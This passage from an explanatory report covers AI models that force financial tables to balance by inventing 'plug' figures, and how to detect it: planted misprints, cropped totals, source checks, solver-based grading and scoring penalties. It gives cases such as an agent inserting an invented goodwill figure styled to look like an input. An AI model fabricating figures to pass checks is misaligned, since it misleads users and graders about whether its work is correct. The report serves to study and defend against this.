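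Ordinary mistakes are probably the more common reason for wrong figures that fit together. Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the attempts with wrong answers in MBABench to misread instructions and 28% to poor professional judgment. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Accounts built on that salary can still balance, because the same wrong amount reduces both cash and profit. Plugs are not among the five main causes the paper lists.

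The finished table seldom shows whether the model adjusted a figure to satisfy the rule. The figures 120, 86, 44 and 250 could come from one misreading and one adjustment, or from two misreadings that happen to cancel. But independent misreadings rarely cancel. If a reader compares tables that pass the check with their sources and keeps finding pairs of errors that offset each other exactly, and the model has not swapped two figures, it is more likely that the model adjusted figures to fit.

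A planted misprint gives a more direct test. The reader changes a printed total from 250 to 260 on pages whose correct figures are known. A model that copies faithfully keeps the parts and writes 260. A model that calculates totals keeps the parts and writes 250. A model that forces the sum writes 260 and makes the parts match, either by changing one or by adding a line of 10. Repeating this on a hundred pages would estimate how often that model forces the sum with that prompt.

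### What forcing does to a pass rate

Even occasional forcing makes a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose that a model copies 1,000 tables and gets 200 wrong. The sum rule fails for 180 of the wrong tables and for 40 correct ones, perhaps because the page has a misprint. Now let the model put a plug into some share of the 220 tables that would fail:

| Failing tables that get a plug | Pass rate | Passing tables that are wrong |
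|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 14.6% |
| All | 100% | 24% |

The pass rate rises even though the passing tables become less accurate. In the bottom row, more tables are wrong than at the start because the model has also put invented figures into the 40 correct tables. On its own, the rise in the pass rate from 78% to 89% doesn't show whether the model is copying figures more accurately or inventing more of them to satisfy the rules.

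A prompt that demands balanced figures, a score that depends on them, or a program that returns every failing table for another attempt can push a model to produce tables that pass. A pass rate is therefore less trustworthy when the model has learned or been given the rule and is pushed to satisfy it than when neither is true.

### Hiding a rule or a total

A model can't fit its figures to a rule that is in neither its training data nor its prompt. Any model trained on company accounts has already learned that a balance sheet balances, so the rules worth withholding from the prompt are those specific to the data, such as a limit on wages per employee or agreement with a figure from a tax return.

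Poeltl and colleagues withheld their 129 grading criteria but gave agents a style guide that asked for a page of checks. The researchers still found many checks that tested nothing. FrontierFinance and GAUGE disclosed their rules, but the tasks and models differ too much across the three studies to show how much withholding the rules helps.

An independently obtained total can catch plugged figures only if the model hasn't seen the same number. If the page prints 250 and an official record also gives 250, a model that adjusts a part until the sum is 250 will pass both comparisons. It is safer to crop the total off the image before the model copies the parts. A program can then add up the parts and compare the sum with a separate reading of the total. Because the model can't adjust the parts to fit a total it hasn't seen, a match is evidence that it copied them correctly.

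### A source for every figure

Requiring a reference for every figure should expose an invented "other assets" line, because there is nowhere on the page for the reference to point. GAUGE requires a source for every key assumption, and a program checks that any spreadsheet cell given as a source exists and isn't empty. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed this check in 2% of their workbooks, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 29% and Kimi K2.6 in 33%.

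Passing that check proves little, because the cell may contain a different number. Even Nandula's stricter check, which looked for the figure in the quotation, accepted many wrong answers. Such checks also wouldn't rule out the unrelated transactions in AccountingBench, because a reference to a real transaction doesn't show that the transaction belongs in the account.

References are better for catching invented figures. In GAUGE, Step 3.7 Flash gave the tobacco company Altria goodwill and intangible assets of 15,000 in every year, past and future. That number does not appear in the accounts the agent had received. The agent also set it in blue, the colour analysts use for typed-in inputs, so it looked like an input. Searching the accounts for the number would have been enough to catch the error.

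### Recalculating from the original inputs

A program can calculate the result without using the model's totals if it starts from data the model didn't produce or alter. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) builds tests on a related principle. An expert describes a business task, such as buying parts for a set of orders, as a list of constraints and a cost to minimize. A solver finds the lowest possible cost. The instructions, starting records, correct solution and grading program all come from the same description, so they are much less likely to contradict each other on what the task requires.

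The grading program then calculates the cost from the purchase orders and other records that the agent leaves in the business software, and compares it with the solver's. It also checks that each record the agent created is linked to the transaction it serves. An order invented to make the numbers fit would lack this link. If a run satisfies every constraint but reports a cost below the proven minimum, Rana and Ivanov treat it as a sign that the test is faulty.

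Rana and Ivanov tried the grading program on 300 tasks. On every task, doing nothing scored zero and the solver's solution got full marks, which is good evidence that the grading works. Agents satisfied every constraint in 25.9% of trials and reached the lowest cost in 17.4%, but Rana and Ivanov did not measure whether agents invented figures to satisfy the constraints. The method also needs a complete and correct description of the task, which exists for a constructed test or a firm's own order system but seldom for a scanned table.

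Recalculating the model's own spreadsheet is easier but proves less. In GAUGE, agents that recalculated their spreadsheets in at least half of their tasks failed the balance test 22.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the others. Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated every time and still failed 40% of the time. In its General Motors forecast, it detected a gap that grew to $60.6 billion but ran out of steps before finding the cause.

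### Allowing an unexplained difference

The simplest remedy is to let the model report figures that don't balance. A table can have a separate line called "unexplained difference", which the program leaves out of every total. In the opening example, the model would report assets of 190, liabilities plus equity of 200 and an unexplained difference of 10, and the reader would know to check the page.

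Allowing models to report contradictions may not be enough if other instructions push them to make the figures agree. In FinBalance, models that were allowed to report contradictory documents did so less reliably after receiving feedback about mismatched totals.

The scoring has to support the permission as well. Suppose that an open gap costs G points, and that a plug costs P points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability c. Adding a plug then lowers the expected score more than leaving the gap does only if

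c × P > G

In the Verizon case, the penalty for an open gap (G) was about 30 points and the penalty for a plug (P) was at most 2, so the plug would have scored better even with a grader that caught every plug. If a grader catches only half of all plugs, the penalty for a plug has to be more than twice the penalty for an open gap for leaving the gap open to score better on average.
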